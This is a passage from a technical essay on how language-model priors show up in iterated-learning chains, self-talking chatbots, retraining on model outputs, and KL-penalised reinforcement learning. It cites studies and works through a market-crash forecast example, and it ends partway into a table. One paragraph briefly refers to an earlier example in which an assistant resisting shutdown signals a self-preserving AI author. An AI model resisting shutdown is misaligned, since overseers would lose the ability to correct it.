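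A forecasting prompt could cause the same caution. Suppose a prompt introduces a forecast that later proved right. The forecast could start with a detailed calculation, which succeeds only if every step is sound, or with the historical average. If most people who attempt the calculation make a mistake, most correct forecasts in the training text will start with the average. The model will tend to start there too, even if it could have done the calculation without error.

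Douglas and colleagues left full-scale language models to later work, and nobody seems to have tested such models directly for incoherence yet. Experiments with slot-machine games give some indirect evidence about the proposed remedy. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) found that language models tend to repeat the most frequent action in the history, even when the history shows a better one. This resembles the deluded player that grew more confident after a loss. Reinforcement learning on the models' own play reduced the tendency but did not remove it. In *When Greedy Wins* (2025), models trained this way lost less reward overall, but they gave up on the best machine too early more often than the pretrained model did. So feedback on a model's own actions can correct some of its mistakes while also teaching it to settle on an answer too soon.

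## Feeding outputs back as new prompts

A company might ask a language model for a market forecast each year and include the previous year's outcome in the prompt, or it might let two copies of a chatbot answer each other. In both cases the model's output helps to produce its next input, so even a slight bias in the model acts again at every step without any retraining. Cognitive scientists developed a theory of such chains before large language models existed, because human languages also pass from one learner to the next.

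### A chain of learners

In *iterated learning*, each learner infers a hypothesis from data and then produces the data for the next learner. For example, a child works out a grammar from what adults say, and later speaks to their own children. *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) analyses a chain in which all learners share a prior P(h) over hypotheses and know how probable each hypothesis makes the data, P(d | h). Each learner samples a hypothesis from the posterior, P(h | d). Griffiths and Kalish prove that this chain converges to the prior, which means that the probability that a learner holds hypothesis h approaches P(h) further along the chain, whatever data the first learner saw.

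To see why, suppose that one learner's hypothesis already has the distribution P(h). The data this learner produces then have the distribution P(d) = Σ_h P(d | h) P(h). The next learner samples from P(h | d), so its hypothesis has the distribution

Σ_d P(h | d) P(d) = Σ_d P(d | h) P(h) = P(h)

The first equality is Bayes' rule, and the second holds because the probabilities of all possible data under h sum to one. The prior is therefore a fixed point of a rule that acts on whole distributions, not on single forecasts.

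Statisticians call this procedure *Gibbs sampling*. To draw pairs (d, h) from a joint distribution, a Gibbs sampler redraws d given the current h, then h given the new d, and repeats. Iterated learning does this for the joint distribution P(d | h) P(h), whose marginal distribution over h is P(h). According to Griffiths and Kalish, the distance between the distribution of h at each step and P(h) shrinks geometrically with the number of steps.

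Convergence also requires that the chain can reach every hypothesis from every other. If two languages disagree about every sentence and speakers never make mistakes, each learner adopts the previous learner's language, so the chain stays where it started. A hypothesis that a chain can enter but never leave is a *sink*. A chain also fails to converge if each learner adopts the opposite language from the previous learner, because it keeps alternating between the two.

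Suppose two hypotheses have prior probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and each learner passes on one piece of data, which matches the learner's own hypothesis 80% of the time. Data matching the first hypothesis raise its probability to 0.56/0.62, or 0.903, and data matching the second lower it to 0.14/0.38, or 0.368. If one learner holds the first hypothesis, the next therefore chooses it with probability 0.8 × 0.903 + 0.2 × 0.368 = 0.796. If the learner holds the second, the next chooses the first with probability 0.475.

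| Learner | Chance of the first hypothesis, starting from the first | Starting from the second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.796 | 0.475 |
| 3 | 0.731 | 0.628 |
| 4 | 0.710 | 0.677 |
| 6 | 0.701 | 0.698 |

Both columns approach 0.70, and each step removes about two thirds of the remaining difference. More data per learner slows this down, because each learner copies the previous one more faithfully. With ten pieces of data per learner, each step removes only about 5% of the difference, and a chain that starts from the second hypothesis has a 34% chance of being at the first after twelve steps.

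### Learners who choose the likeliest hypothesis

The result changes if each learner adopts the hypothesis with the highest posterior probability instead of sampling one. With the 0.7/0.3 prior, each learner adopts whichever hypothesis the data favor, since even data for the second hypothesis make it more likely than the first (0.63 against 0.37). The chain switches in either direction with probability 0.2, so in the long run it spends half its time at each hypothesis. With a 0.9/0.1 prior, data for the second hypothesis are too weak to overcome the prior, so every learner chooses the first hypothesis regardless of the data.

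In this example, any prior between 0.5 and 0.8 for the first hypothesis leads to a share of 0.50, and any prior above 0.8 leads to a share of 1. Someone who saw only the long-run shares could not tell a prior of 0.55 from one of 0.75.

The chain can also exaggerate a weak preference. Suppose that half of the data fit both hypotheses equally well, and the rest match the learner's hypothesis 80% of the time as before. When the data fit both equally well, a learner who picks the most likely hypothesis always picks the first, even if its prior probability is only 0.51. The long-run share of the first hypothesis is then 0.6/0.7, or 86%, by the formula from Griffiths and Kalish.

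Kirby, Dowman and Griffiths (2007), in *Innateness and culture in the evolution of language*, showed that cultural transmission can magnify weak biases in this way. *Simplicity and Specificity in Language* concludes from this that a feature found in almost every human language need not reflect a strong constraint in the mind. Similarly, if every chain ends with the same kind of output, the language model may have had only a slight preference for it.

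### A market inside the chain

The crash forecast can form a chain of this kind. Suppose that each January a program prompts the model only with whether the market crashed last year, and the model writes either "20%" or "90%". The model treats the two figures as hypotheses about the market, with a prior of 70% on "20%", and samples its forecast from the posterior. Both figures are fixed points, so the market produces data as the model assumes, and the theorem applies.

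After a calm year the model writes "20%" with probability 0.95, and after a crash with probability 0.34. In the long run it writes "20%" in 70% of years, and the market crashes in 41% of all years. Every forecast is correct when the model issues it, and the prior determines how often the market crashes.

Now suppose that the model always writes the likelier figure, as under greedy decoding, so it writes "20%" after a calm year and "90%" after a crash. A year with a 20% forecast has a crash one time in five, which switches the next forecast to "90%". A year with a 90% forecast is calm one time in ten, which switches the next forecast back to "20%". In the long run, the model therefore publishes "90%" in two thirds of years, even though the prior favours "20%" by more than two to one. Crashes also occur in two thirds of years.

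The theorem also depends on the model being right about how its readers respond. If investors ignored the forecasts and the market crashed in 20% of years regardless, a model that sampled would write "20%" in 83% of years. That long-run share would depend on the real crash rate as well as the prior.

### Reading a model's prior from a chain

If the theorem holds for a learner, an experimenter can find the learner's prior by running a chain and seeing where it ends. Psychologists first did this with people. Kalish (2007) confirmed the prediction with participants who learned a relationship between two quantities. *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning* (Chazelle and Wang, 2016) describes a similar experiment. The first participant saw points scattered around a falling line and tried to reproduce them from memory for the next participant. Nine repetitions later, the points lay along a rising line,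 apparently because people expect two quantities to increase together.

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, applied the method to GPT-4. They ran 100 chains of 12 steps for each task at temperature 1. In one task, GPT-4 read how many DNA fragments had switched on a gene with and without exposure to a protein, and estimated the strength of the protein's effect and of the background cause. A program then used those estimates to generate new results for the next prompt. The chains started from four different combinations of strengths and, by the researchers' test, converged by step 7 when the protein promoted the gene's activity and by step 8 when the protein suppressed it.

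Zhu and Griffiths then used the distribution at the end of the chains as the prior in a Bayesian model, to test whether it predicted GPT-4's answers to separate causal questions. The model's predictions correlated with GPT-4's answers at 0.86 for promoting causes and 0.79 for suppressing ones, compared with 0.85 and 0.72 under a flat prior, which treats all causal strengths as equally likely. The flat prior had a slightly smaller average error on suppressing causes. The distribution from the chains therefore helps to predict GPT-4's judgments, though for promoting causes it improves little on the flat prior.

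In another task, GPT-4 read the result of ten coin flips and predicted the number of heads in a hundred more. A program then simulated ten new flips, using the predicted share as the probability of heads, and the result became the next prompt. Most chains ended near 0% or 100% heads. If this U-shaped distribution is GPT-4's prior, GPT-4 expects a coin to land almost always on the same side. Chains run with people produce a similar distribution.

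Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, offer an explanation that doesn't require such a belief. Suppose a model that reads "seven heads in ten" always answers "seventy in a hundred". Ten new flips at that rate may by chance give eight heads or five, and the model then repeats the new share. The share keeps changing at random until a set of ten flips has 0 or 10 heads, after which it stays fixed. If θ is the share of heads, the average value of θ(1 − θ) falls by a tenth at each step, so after twelve steps it is 28% of its starting value and many chains have reached an extreme.

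Chance alone moves the share of heads, so its average never changes, and a chain that starts with seven heads ends at all heads 70% of the time. Zhu and Griffiths started their coin chains at shares of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. From those starts, a model that merely repeated its input would have produced a roughly symmetrical U-shaped distribution.

Cui and Yu varied the starting number of heads to tell the two explanations apart. The start should affect where a chain ends if the model repeats the observed share of heads, but not if it samples from a posterior. The endpoints of GPT-4o-mini's chains depended on the start in the way the repetition explanation predicts, even at temperature 1. The chains of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku settled around 50% heads from every start, and those of Llama 3.1 70B settled towards low shares.

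GPT-4o's chains always ended at all heads because the model avoided predicting zero heads, which left all heads as the only sink. Cui and Yu do not think the model believes that coins always land heads. Their test can show that a chain is not sampling from the model's prior, if the endpoint depends on the start, but it can't show that a chain is. In the earlier example, the learners who chose the most likely hypothesis settled on 0.50 wherever they started, even though their prior was 0.70.

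Results were more consistent when Cui and Yu asked the models how long a man of a given age would live, then drew the next man's age at random from one up to the predicted lifespan. All six models converged to similar distributions whatever the starting age. A model that chose the lifespan under which the given age was most probable would have answered with that age, so the models were using background knowledge. The method therefore seems more trustworthy for quantities that models know something about. It is harder to check for forecasts, where it would be most useful. Zhu and Griffiths also ran chains on the arrival of superhuman AI and on a colony on Mars, and found the distributions plausible, but nobody can yet compare them with the outcomes.

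All of these models were chatbots, so the chains at best measured each model's prior after post-training. The theorem also requires the model to respond to its prompt as a Bayesian would, an assumption Zhu and Griffiths take from earlier theoretical work on simplified text. A direct test would compare a base model's chains with the probabilities the same model assigns to each answer when the prompt contains no data.

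### Conversations between copies

Open-ended conversations between chatbots can settle into recurring patterns, even though nobody chooses the hypotheses or generates the data from a known rule. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, ran twenty-turn debates on twenty controversial topics with seven language models. In some debates two copies of the same model took opposite sides, and in others two different models did. They converted each response into a list of 384 numbers representing its meaning, and subtracted the topic's average so that differences between topics would not dominate.

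Debates between two copies of a model started close together and moved apart over the turns, towards regions that differed from model to model. The same happened when both copies had a neutral role, and when the researchers repeated some of the debates. The models also argued differently. Another language model rated Nemotron's agreement with its partner at 0.84 on a scale from 0 to 1, and Grok 4.1's at 0.12. Claude Haiku commented on the conversation itself far more than any other model did.

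One of the paper's measures is weaker than it looks. For each model, Ko and Geiping divide the average squared distance to the nearest other model's endpoints by the spread of its own endpoints, and they count any result above one as separation. But this ratio equals

1 + (spread of the other model's endpoints + squared distance between the two centres) / own spread

The score therefore exceeds one even if both models end in the same places. With equal spreads, identical endpoints would score 2, and four of the eight scores in the paper are below that. The repeated debates and the ratings of conversational style are better evidence that endpoints depend more on the model than on the topic. Twenty turns may also be too few to show that a conversation has stopped changing.

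When two different models debated, their final responses were on average 24% closer together than the endpoints each had reached when debating a copy of itself. Often one model moved further than the other. GPT-4.1 nano moved about two thirds of the way towards its partner's usual endpoint, and Claude Haiku only about a quarter. The theorem does not cover such pairs, because it assumes that all learners have the same prior. *Interindividual Variation Refuses to Go Away* reports that Navarro and colleagues found that stronger biases prevail when learners with different biases share a chain. Claude Haiku's influence would fit that result, but Ko and Geiping did not measure the strength of each model's preferences.

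The best-known endpoint comes from Anthropic's 2025 report on Claude Opus 4. According to Ko and Geiping, more than 90% of conversations between copies of the model went through philosophical discussion and mutual gratitude, then ended in exchanges of symbols with a tiny vocabulary. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor state.

The writer Scott Alexander has suggested that each copy returns a slightly stronger version of the other's positive tone. A small effect per turn would be enough to make that tone common. If 5% of conversations opened with it and each turn multiplied the odds by 1.2, 67% would have it after twenty turns and 93% after thirty.

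Bayesian inference about who is writing would not produce such a steady drift. In the earlier shutdown example, the probability that a self-preserving AI is writing rises to 87% if the assistant resists and falls to 8% if it accepts. Weighted by how often the model would write each reply, these average to exactly the original 30%. If the author is fixed, the probability that it is a particular kind of writer can change a lot within one conversation, but its average over many conversations stays the same. Something else must cause the drift. The training text might contain many dialogues that grow warmer, post-training might reward warmth, or the model might give too much weight to the tone of the preceding text.

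### Narrowing over a thousand rounds

Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, ran much longer conversations, in which three copies of a model talked for 1,000 rounds with no assigned topic or task. They ran three of these conversations with each of five models. The copies kept using new words, but the meaning of what they wrote soon stopped moving further from where it started. People discussing the same topics on Reddit covered a wider range of meanings in the same amount of text.

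Kong and colleagues then tried thirteen kinds of intervention, mostly in runs of 200 rounds, and none reliably widened the range of coherent ideas. Raising the temperature from 0 to 2 made one model's vocabulary about 36 times larger, but the distance in meaning from the opening fell from 0.15 to 0.02. Neither mixing different models nor inserting random material every thirty rounds helped. A single model that read only its own output also levelled off, so the effect does not require a partner that agrees too readily. Reducing one model's tendency to agree by 58% also made no difference.

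Kong and colleagues suggest that a possible cause is the way a model uses earlier text to predict what comes next. They found that components of Llama 3 8B called *induction heads* look up sequences that have already occurred and make them more probable. In 61% of the cases they examined, the retrieved sequence was the model's top prediction. The induction heads became somewhat more active as the conversation went on. Such copying would make any early pattern more persistent.

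These results are clearer evidence of narrowing than of attraction to a particular endpoint. The standard runs all began with the same instructions, which stayed in the prompt throughout, so late text that resembles early text may reflect those instructions. To establish an attractor, researchers would have to start conversations from very different points and show that they converge. The endpoints also differed between models. For example, DeepSeek-V3 moved towards collectivist language and Phi-4 towards individualist language, and a classifier could still tell which model had written the late text.

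### How much of the conversation the model remembers

In the theorem, each learner sees only what the previous learner produced. A chatbot usually sees the whole conversation, which grows with every turn. Chazelle and Wang prove that growing data can prevent convergence to the prior. If h is the starting hypothesis, p its prior probability and n the number of hypotheses, each learner in an endless chain still holds h with probability at least 1 − ε, provided that learner t receives

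m_t = (4 / D²) ln(nt / (εp))

pieces of data. Here D measures how different the data from h are from those of its closest rival. In the two-hypothesis example D² is 0.36. To keep the less likely hypothesis alive with a probability of 95%, it would be enough to give the first learner 55 pieces of data, the tenth 80 and the hundredth 106. Because the requirement grows only logarithmically, a slow increase is sufficient.

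A conversation's transcript grows much faster than that, but its later turns depend on earlier ones, so they are not independent data. On the simulator view, a conversation between copies is one long document, and the model's distribution over possible authors narrows as the document grows. If the opening leaves a 70% chance of one kind of author and a 30% chance of another, about 70% of conversations should settle on the first kind and the rest on the second. Individual conversations would rarely switch. The prior would therefore show up when comparing many conversations, but not in the late turns of a single one.

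If conversations with very different openings all end in the same state, the theorem is harder to apply as an explanation when the transcript keeps growing, because the openings should continue to matter. The model would have to strongly favor that ending after almost any opening, or its outputs would have to stop depending much on the opening. A program that passed on only the latest message would come closer to the theorem's conditions, but a short message such as a farewell could then become a sink, because the only natural reply to it is another farewell.

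Some conversations end in exact repetition. Ko and Geiping cite earlier work in which repeated paraphrasing led a model to alternate between two versions of a text. Griffiths and Kalish exclude such cycles from their convergence result. A chain stuck in a cycle never visits the other hypotheses, so its final text is weak evidence of the probability the model assigns to them.

### Which stage of training sets the endpoints

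If pretraining determined how these conversations end, models with the same pretraining should end them in similar ways. We can check this with the Olmo models, whose developers have released copies from several stages of post-training. In thirty-turn conversations started with five open-ended prompts, copies that had only learned to imitate example conversations mostly exchanged empty offers of help, often repeated word for word. Copies further trained on pairs of better and worse replies wrote programming tutorials and fantasy stories whose plots kept advancing. Copies from early in reinforcement learning discussed physics and gene editing, but later in that stage four of the five conversations ended in short, meditative messages.

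Later training therefore changed the endpoints while the pretraining stayed the same. The offers of help also seem to come from the example conversations, since ordinary web text rarely contains two assistants thanking each other. However, five conversations per copy are too few to measure frequencies, and the finished Olmo models had no single characteristic endpoint of the kind Ko and Geiping describe for other models.

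Under a different hypothesis, pretraining plays a larger role. A long conversation between two assistants is unlike anything in post-training, so a chatbot might gradually lose its trained character and fall back on its base model's habits. The earliest Olmo copies repeated themselves most, which would fit this hypothesis. But the Olmo comparison did not include the base model, so it can't show what those habits are.

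Kong and colleagues found the same narrowing in two "uncensored" models, which users had trained further to refuse fewer requests. This is evidence against safety training as the sole cause, but these models had been through other post-training, which could also have caused the narrowing. A tendency to copy earlier text probably comes from pretraining, since documents often repeat phrases. That tendency could explain why conversations get stuck, but not why one model gets stuck on gratitude and another on offers of help.

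An experiment could separate the effects of pretraining and post-training by giving a base model and its post-trained versions the same openings, laid out as a transcript of two AI systems talking. If the base model's conversations ended in gratitude or meditation as often as those of the post-trained versions, the pretraining prior would be the likely source of the preference for these endings. If the base model's conversations ended in many different ways, post-training would have to be the source, and the repeated exchange would only have amplified the preference.

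## Training later models on earlier models' outputs

When two chatbots talk to each other, their parameters stay the same. But developers also train new models on text that older models wrote or influenced, so the learned distribution can change from one model to the next.

A model's forecast of a market crash can influence the next model's training text in two ways. Someone may post the forecast online, where developers later collect it, or investors may read it and sell their shares, causing a crash that newspapers report. Either way, the text already exists when training starts, so the new model's predictions can't change the text they are scored on. Johannes Treutlein makes this point in a 2022 blog post, *Training goals for large language models*, where he allows for earlier outputs having influenced the training text, as long as developers never train the model on evaluations of its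 own predictions. Successive models can still settle on a self-consistent prediction, because each one learns from text about a world that the previous model influenced.

The two ways can lead to different predictions. Suppose that the first model makes forecasts for many similar markets, writing "20%" with probability 0.7 and "90%" with probability 0.3. A successor that learns to imitate those forecasts also writes them in a ratio of 70 to 30. A successor that learns only from what the markets did sees crashes in 41% of cases, the weighted average of the two forecasts. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, write the general rule as

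P(Y | X) = ∫ P(Y | Ŷ, X) P(Ŷ | X) dŶ

where X is what the predictor knew, Ŷ its prediction and Y the outcome. The old predictor's habits, P(Ŷ | X), are therefore part of what the new one learns. In the example, the second model publishes 0.41, and later forecasts approach 0.2. The forecasts of 0.9 disappear, although every one of them was correct.

Retraining on outcomes applies f once per generation. A model also applies f repeatedly when it reasons step by step about its own forecast, but in retraining the results come from real markets. The first model, trained only on human text, makes the starting forecast from its pretraining prior. Later forecasts approach 0.2 or 0.9 depending on which basin that forecast falls in.

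### When retraining settles

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give the standard theory of such sequences. They write D(θ) for the distribution of the data after people have acted on the predictions of a model with parameters θ. The model's *performative risk* is its expected loss on those data:

PR(θ) = E_{Z∼D(θ)} ℓ(Z; θ)

A model is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest performative risk. It is *performatively stable* if

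θ_S = argmin_θ E_{Z∼D(θ_S)} ℓ(Z; θ)

The second formula keeps the data that θ_S produced fixed and varies only the model compared with θ_S. A stable model is thus the best fit to the data it produced, so retraining on them returns the same model. In the crash example, the stable forecasts are the three fixed points, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9. Under squared-error loss, the optimal forecast is 1. The market then crashes 95% of the time, and the expected loss is 0.05, compared with 0.09 for a forecast of 0.9 and 0.16 for a forecast of 0.2.

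Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a unique stable model if

ε < γ / β

Here ε limits how far the data can shift when the parameters change by a given amount. The loss must curve upwards everywhere by at least γ, and β limits how quickly its gradient can change with the parameters or the data. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* adds that after t rounds, the distance from the stable model is at most (εβ/γ)ᵗ times the original distance.

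For a single published probability and a squared error, γ and β are both 2, and ε is the steepest slope of f. The condition then requires the slope of f to be below 1 everywhere. The crash function does not meet it, because its slope reaches 1.5. If the slope were below 1 everywhere, the first model's forecast would eventually make no difference. So when models learn from outcomes, the first model's prior can have a lasting effect only if people react strongly to at least some forecasts.

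The theorem is only a rough guide to language models, because a neural network's loss is not convex in its parameters. Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can fail to converge if any one of the theorem's conditions is missing. Even when retraining converges, the resulting model may be poor. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs a case in which retraining converges to the only stable model, which has the highest performative risk of any model.

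Treutlein's post describes three imaginary training processes in which such a sequence behaves differently. In one, developers copy a model, have it generate a token after a fixed prompt, and train it for one step on that token. Repeating this might eventually make the model confident in a single token. In another, the model predicts a number n and then trains on n + 1, so its predictions grow forever. If it trains on n + 1 modulo 10 instead, it may cycle through the ten digits. In the last two processes, no prediction matches the number the model then trains on, so no stable model exists, even though every training step moves the model towards its target. Treutlein calls these processes unrealistic, but he thinks close copies of a model will probably contribute to a training corpus.

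Once successive models have settled on one prediction, their data may also contain no evidence about the alternatives. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues show that if a predictor always gives the same answer in the same situation, its records don't generally reveal what a different answer would have caused. For example, if every model publishes 0.2, the next model's data contain no market that has reacted to 0.9. Random variation in the predictions can solve this problem if the records include the predictions. A language model that samples its forecasts provides this variation, at least until retraining stops it from producing one of the two figures.

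### Drift and learned bias

When models train on their own outputs for many generations and the text degenerates, this is usually called *model collapse*. Shumailov and colleagues made the problem widely known with a 2024 paper in *Nature*, which reported that rare content disappears and does not come back. A chain of models can lose content in two ways, which have opposite implications for the first model's prior.

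One is sampling error. The blog post *Training models on their own outputs* shows that models which only match the frequencies in their predecessor's output drift at random until one answer remains, as in the earlier coin-flip chains. A chain of such forecasters ends with every forecast at "20%" in 70% of cases, so the final answer is random, with probabilities set by the first model's prior.

With 1,000 forecasts per generation, this drift is very slow for common answers. But an answer with a probability of one in a thousand has a 37% chance of not appearing in the first generation, in which case no later model can learn it. The post applies the process to Shakespeare, using a simple model that predicts each word from the one before. After 10,000 steps, almost nothing was left but sentences such as "Please you see then?"

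The prior can also bias every generation. Suppose that developers always start from the same base model, which gives "20%" a probability of 0.7, and that each round of training moves this probability nine tenths of the way to the share of "20%" forecasts in the training text. If only 30% of forecasts in the first training text are "20%", the expected share is 56% after ten generations and 68% after thirty. It approaches 70% from any starting text, much as iterated learning converges to the learners' prior.

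*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) lists three errors that build up over the generations. Statistical approximation error comes from finite samples and causes drift. Functional expressivity error comes from limits on what the network can represent, and functional approximation error comes from how training fits it. More samples reduce only the first error. Running the same chain several times can help distinguish drift from bias, because drift moves the runs apart while a shared bias brings them together.

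### Ten generations of self-training

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, made this comparison with LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B. They began with 50,000 passages of ordinary text. In each of ten generations, the current model generated 50,000 continuations of short prompts, and they trained the original base model on those continuations. Only the data passed from one generation to the next, so every learner started with the same prior. They ran each condition with five random seeds.

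The theory behind the experiment comes partly from a 2024 proof by Ren and colleagues. According to Guo and colleagues, the proof shows that self-training steadily amplifies a model's prior biases if the model learns from its prompt in an approximately Bayesian way. Guo and colleagues extended this result to training that changes the model's parameters, but they call the link to iterated learning a structural correspondence, not a mathematical equivalence.

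The runs moved closer together, as the Jensen–Shannon divergence between them, a measure of how much distributions differ, fell from 0.042 to 0.019. By generation 10, the text in all five runs mostly followed subject–verb–object order, used fewer kinds of construction, and had more regular grammar. The rarest quarter of constructions kept 32% of its original diversity, compared with 88% for the most common quarter. Constructions that depend on context, such as rhetorical questions, disappeared after about four generations on average, and purely syntactic ones after about nine.

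The verbs are the best evidence of a learned bias. By generation 3, models had begun to write "wringed" instead of "wrung", but they largely kept "went" through the last generation. Regular forms also became more common in German and Turkish. Sampling error alone would not push every run in the same direction, and a method that drops improbable words should have kept "wrung", which is far more common than "wringed" in human text.

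The fall in divergence is weaker evidence. All runs sampled at a temperature of 0.8 and discarded the least probable 5% of next-token probability. This removes much the same rare content from every run, so the runs differ less whether or not they are approaching the model's prior. Lower temperatures also led to more regular text at generation 10. Guo and colleagues interpret this as faster convergence, but it could mean that the endpoint depends on the sampling method. The runs were also still changing. The share of regular English verb forms rose by 0.025 per generation between generations 5 and 7, and by 0.023 per generation between generations 7 and 10.

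Starting from different text is a better test of convergence. Guo and colleagues also started LLaMA-2 from artificial text with perfectly regular grammar, and measured how systematically sentences with similar meanings had similar structures. The score went from 0.41 to 0.31 when they started from ordinary text, and from 0.52 to 0.33 when they started from the artificial text. A shared bias would produce this convergence, though the evidence is limited to one measure and two starting points. Both scores rose slightly for three generations before falling, which the result from Ren and colleagues doesn't predict.

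Filtering the text changed the endpoint. In one condition, a larger model scored each passage on question answering, consistency and summarisation, and the researchers kept only the highest-scoring 70% for the next training set. In another, they kept a random 70%. The table gives the results for LLaMA-2 with ordinary starting text.

| Measure | Start | No filter, generation 10 | Random 70% | Best 70% |
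|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of regular verb forms | 0.62 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| Match between meaning and structure | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| Accuracy on new sentence structures | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.41 |

The random filter had almost no effect, so the benefit came from which passages the scoring model kept. A scoring model from a different family gave nearly the same result on the match between meaning and structure (0.47). With the quality filter, verbs still became more regular, but more slowly.

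### Keeping human text

Human text also pulls a chain away from the first model's prior. In a simple experiment with a linear classifier, *Training models on their own outputs* found that keeping 1% of true data was enough to stop the classifier from drifting far. A persistent bias takes more human text to correct. In the earlier example, where the base model gives "20%" a probability of 0.7 and people write it 30% of the time, adding 10% human text to every generation brings the long-run share of "20%" down only to 51%, while adding 50% brings it down to 37%.

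When models learn from outcomes, events that no forecast has influenced play the same role. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, analyse data in which a share α comes from such events, and show that the condition for convergence relaxes to

ε < γ / ((1 − α) β)

In the crash example, this means that only one stable forecast remains if more than a third of the markets in the data ignore forecasts. A smaller share can be enough, depending on how often those markets crash. If a tenth of the markets ignore forecasts and 10% of those crash, the only stable forecast is about 0.18, and retraining ends there even if the first model forecasts 0.9. If 60% of them crash, there are two stable forecasts, 0.27 and 0.85, and the first model's forecast still determines which one retraining reaches. Lee and Zrnic also let the outside events change over time, in which case the stable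 forecast moves and retraining has to follow it.

Researchers disagree about how much human text generative models need to avoid collapse. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* describes work in which a sufficiently high share of real data keeps training stable, but also says that even a small share of synthetic data can cause collapse. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites a similar result, in which collapse persists even when real and synthetic data are mixed. Part of the disagreement is over what "model collapse" means. Guo and colleagues mention a 2025 paper that found eight definitions of the term.

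### Adding text without deleting the old

Many early experiments replaced the whole training set in each generation. Most old pages stay on the web, so a more realistic chain adds new text to the existing data. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* reports a dispute about whether adding data this way prevents collapse or only delays it.

The distinction between drift and bias may explain some of that dispute. Accumulating data almost stops drift. In the coin-flip chains, each set of ten flips replaced the last, so the average value of θ(1 − θ), where θ is the share of heads, shrank towards zero. If each set is instead added to a pool that began with ten flips, the average never falls below about 94% of its starting value, because each new set is a smaller part of the total.

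Accumulation only slows a bias. In the example where each round of training keeps a tenth of the base model's original preference, replacement leaves 35% of the starting text's distance from that preference after ten generations and practically none after a hundred. Accumulation in equal batches leaves 81% after ten generations and about 65% after a hundred, and the percentage continues to fall. Accumulation therefore preserves the influence of whatever text came first, which holds back the model's bias if that text was human but preserves the first model's tendencies if most of it came from that model.

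Real corpora may not grow in equal batches. *ForTIFAI* (2025) simulates a web where new human text keeps appearing, but its share declines because synthetic text grows faster. It counts the generations until performance drops below a threshold. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) proposes accumulating only examples whose answers a strong labeller has verified, and retraining the same base model on all of them each time. It defines collapse as worse performance on held-out data. Such a measure could miss a shift between self-consistent forecasts, such as 0.2 and 0.9, because each is correct once published.

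### Human curation

People also filter the outputs that later models train on when they share some articles, delete others, or pick the better of two images. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* describes a 2024 proof that if people select each generation's training data according to a fixed preference, the models converge to the outputs with the highest expected reward under that preference.

In the crash example, suppose that websites keep only articles whose headline prediction came true. Each generation of selection multiplies the odds of "90%" by 9/8, as each correct prediction did in the stories about a forecaster who is never wrong. The share of "90%" rises from 30% to 58% after ten generations and to 94% after thirty. Each model still only fits existing text, but the selection rewards forecasts for coming true, as a scoring rule would. The first prior affects how long the change takes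 but not where it ends, unless that prior ruled out "90%" entirely.

Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, prove that models can keep producing more than one kind of output if groups with different preferences select the training text. Under certain conditions, the models converge to a stable mixture, the weighted *Nash bargaining solution*, which maximises the product of the groups' gains, each raised to the power of that group's weight. In the simplest case, a group with weight 0.6 wants only "20%" and a group with weight 0.4 wants only "90%". If q is the share of "20%", the product q^0.6 (1 − q)^0.4 is largest at q = 0.6. The first model's 70/30 prior does not appear in this calculation, so the final mixture depends on who selects the text and how much of it they select.

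## Post-training: when a reward outweighs the prior

After pretraining, developers usually train a language model by *reinforcement learning*. The model writes several answers, a person or program gives each a number called a *reward*, and the training makes highly rewarded answers more probable. A reward could make a model prefer "90%" to "20%" even if its pretraining text favoured "20%". But pretraining text can still affect a finished chatbot, as the experiments with documents about aligned AI showed. The question is therefore how strong a reward must be to outweigh the prior.

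### The original distribution times a reward

If training maximised only the average reward, the best possible model would always write the single answer with the highest reward. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this *distribution collapse*, and point out that it would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. Developers often prevent it with a *KL penalty*, which charges the model for moving away from its original distribution. If π₀ is the original distribution, π the new one and r(x) the reward for text x, training then maximises

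J(π) = Σ_x π(x) r(x) − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

The number β sets the price of moving away. Writing out the divergence and collecting terms gives

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π\*), where π\*(x) = π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z

Z is the constant that makes the probabilities in π\* sum to one, so β log Z does not depend on π. The remaining divergence is zero when π equals π\* and positive otherwise, so π\* is the best distribution. π\* multiplies the original probability of each text by exp(r(x)/β). Two texts with equal rewards therefore keep their original ratio, and a text whose original probability is zero stays at zero.

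This has the form of Bayes' rule, with π₀ as the prior and exp(r(x)/β) as the likelihood. For rewards that are never positive, Korbak and colleagues make this interpretation exact by treating exp(r(x)) as the probability that text x meets some standard. If β is 1, π\* is the original distribution conditioned on meeting that standard. For example, if the reward is the log probability that a text is inoffensive, the best model writes what the original model would write, given that the result is inoffensive. A smaller β gives the evidence more weight, so β = 0.2 has the same effect as counting it five times.

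In the crash example, suppose that the original model writes "20%" with probability 0.7 and "90%" with probability 0.3, and that the reward is the expected log score after publication, −0.50 for "20%" and −0.33 for "90%". The difference before rounding is 0.175, so the odds of "90%" to "20%" become

(0.3 / 0.7) · exp(0.175 / β)

The two forecasts are equally likely when β = 0.175 / ln(7/3), or about 0.21.

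| β | Probability of "90%" | Frequency of crashes |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.30 | 0.41 |
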